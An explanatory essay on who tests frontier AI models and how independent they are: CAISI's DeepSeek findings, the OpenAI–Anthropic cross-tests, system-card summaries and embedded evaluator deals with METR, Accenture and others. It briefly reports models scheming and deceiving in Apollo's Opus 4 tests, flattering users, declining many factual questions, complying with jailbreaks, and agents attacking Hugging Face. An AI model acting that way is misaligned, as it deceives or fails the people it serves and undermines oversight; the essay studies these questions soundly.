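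In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford called CAISI's evaluation a political "hit piece". He makes models without safety restrictions, so he has a stake in the argument. He objected that outsiders couldn't reproduce the private benchmarks, that CAISI had tested for Chinese bias but not American bias, and that it had left out open models such as Llama and Mistral, which might be just as easy to jailbreak.

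Some of these objections are sound. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, so the government had chosen both the target and some of the questions. A test for Chinese propaganda can't show which country's models are less biased overall. But CAISI included one open US model, gpt-oss, and the difference between 94% and 8% is far too large to be noise. Hartford himself accepted that DeepSeek's models were easier to jailbreak and attributed this to lower spending on safety training. He may well be right, but a company that builds a product on the model faces the same risk whatever the cause.

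CAISI's later work on DeepSeek V4 Pro gives some reason to trust its measurements. CAISI fixed its tests in advance, and NIST reports that CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own score on one benchmark to rule out errors in its set-up. CAISI judged the Chinese frontier to be about eight months behind the American one. It also found V4 Pro cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. An agency that only wanted to discredit DeepSeek would have had little reason to publish the cost finding.

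### Who decides what CAISI publishes

In June 2026, White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing assessments of models while they implemented a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The order gave security agencies a larger role in testing. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible. He praised its DeepSeek research for helping businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms".

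In November, the Associated Press reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, had no permanent leader and was informally reporting to a White House office. CAISI has not stopped publishing entirely. Its assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, contains figures from 17 July, and on 24 November CAISI released NIST's draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for public comment.

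If CAISI publishes assessments of Chinese models but keeps those of American ones confidential, readers will get a lopsided picture even if every number is correct. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the government's voluntary programme for testing models before release did not require anyone to publish the results or name the companies that took part. The administration later refused to give key documents about the programme to a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

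### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

Rival developers have the skill to test each other's models, but they compete for the same customers. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models and published the results on the same day in August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of its outer safeguards so that the other could see how the models themselves behaved.

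The results did not consistently favour either company. OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more often and made more errors. Anthropic judged o3 to be at least as well behaved as its own models overall, but found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more likely to help with simulated misuse. All the models except o3 showed some tendency to flatter users.

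Both companies warned against treating the results as a like-for-like comparison, because each knew its own models much better and had different access to the other's. A developer knows which settings suit its model and may already have fixed the faults that its own tests reveal. A ranking would also depend on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. By the time the results appeared, OpenAI had released GPT-5, which Anthropic had not tested.

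The exercise was still useful because it let each company look for problems the other's tests might miss. It was not independent in the way that METR's work is, since each company knew its rival was about to publish a report on its models.

### How "tested by" becomes "approved by"

Developers often summarise outside tests in their system cards. A card may name the evaluator and quote a sentence or two. The developer decides which of the evaluator's findings the public sees, unless the evaluator has the right to publish separately. A reader who sees a respected name can easily assume that the evaluator approved the release.

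Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 shows why that assumption is unsafe. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found that an early version schemed and deceived so often that it advised against deploying it. Anthropic published this advice, said it had dealt with the underlying problems, and released a later version. It was accurate to say that Apollo had tested the model, but this did not mean that Apollo had approved its release.

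Government testers don't certify models. When the British government set up UK AISI in 2023, it said the institute's evaluations would not aim to label any system as safe. In the United States, a company can announce that it takes part in the government's testing programme, as Google did, but the public cannot see what the testers found.

An evaluator can also agree with a company's conclusion but not with its reasoning. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the method behind one of Anthropic's risk reports but affirmed that the risk was low. A press release could accurately quote METR's conclusion and leave out its criticism of the method. Readers should therefore look for the evaluator's own report and check which version the evaluator tested, what it asked to see and whether it objected to anything.

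### What publishing a dangerous capability does to a reputation

A finding that a model is dangerous can improve its developer's reputation as well as harm it. If a company reports that its model can carry out cyberattacks, a customer may conclude that the model is very good with software, an official may see a threat, and a researcher may credit the company for its honesty. All three conclusions are reasonable, and the finding alone doesn't show which matters most. No published experiment appears to have measured which impression readers form.

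In a November 2026 report, METR concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and an investor could read faster progress as good news, while someone worried about losing control of AI could read it as a warning. Anthropic had also invited METR in, shared unreleased benchmark scores and let it interview researchers, which is evidence of openness.

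That openness had limits. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had reached its conclusions independently, but added that "we redacted a lot". He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up as well. That may be right, but outsiders can't judge it without seeing the details.

Who discloses a result also affects how people judge the company. CAISI, not DeepSeek, published the 94% figure for malicious requests, so DeepSeek looked less safe and got no credit for candour. A company that neither runs such tests nor lets others run them can avoid such findings and the bad press that follows. Comparing companies only by the dangers they have admitted would therefore favour those that test least.

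### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators have usually received a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests at that stage could not have prevented the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo had a stake in the idea because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but its point about timing still holds.

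Accenture was the first company Anthropic named for embedded evaluation. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies say they each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, although Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better.

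Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the standard that evaluators should own no shares in the company and should not depend on it. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic, but it could still lose business if it published something damaging.

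METR's arrangement, announced in October, is stronger. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR staff received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic can ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's design. METR may say whether it thinks a removal was justified and describe in general terms what it removed, so readers would at least know where the gaps are.

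UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without permission. Only METR has reached the highest level so far. An announcement that Anthropic "works with independent evaluators" could therefore refer to any of these three arrangements.

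OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) called them credible partners but argued that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI described the agreements as a first phase, so later ones may go further. Its commitments are voluntary, and it can still restrict or end an evaluator's access.

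State law has so far affected what developers disclose more than what evaluators can see. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model's catastrophic risks. It does not require them to hire an evaluator or give one access to anything in particular. Congress could override even the disclosure rule. A draft federal bill that Anthropic wrote would have replaced significant parts of state AI law, according to Mowshowitz.
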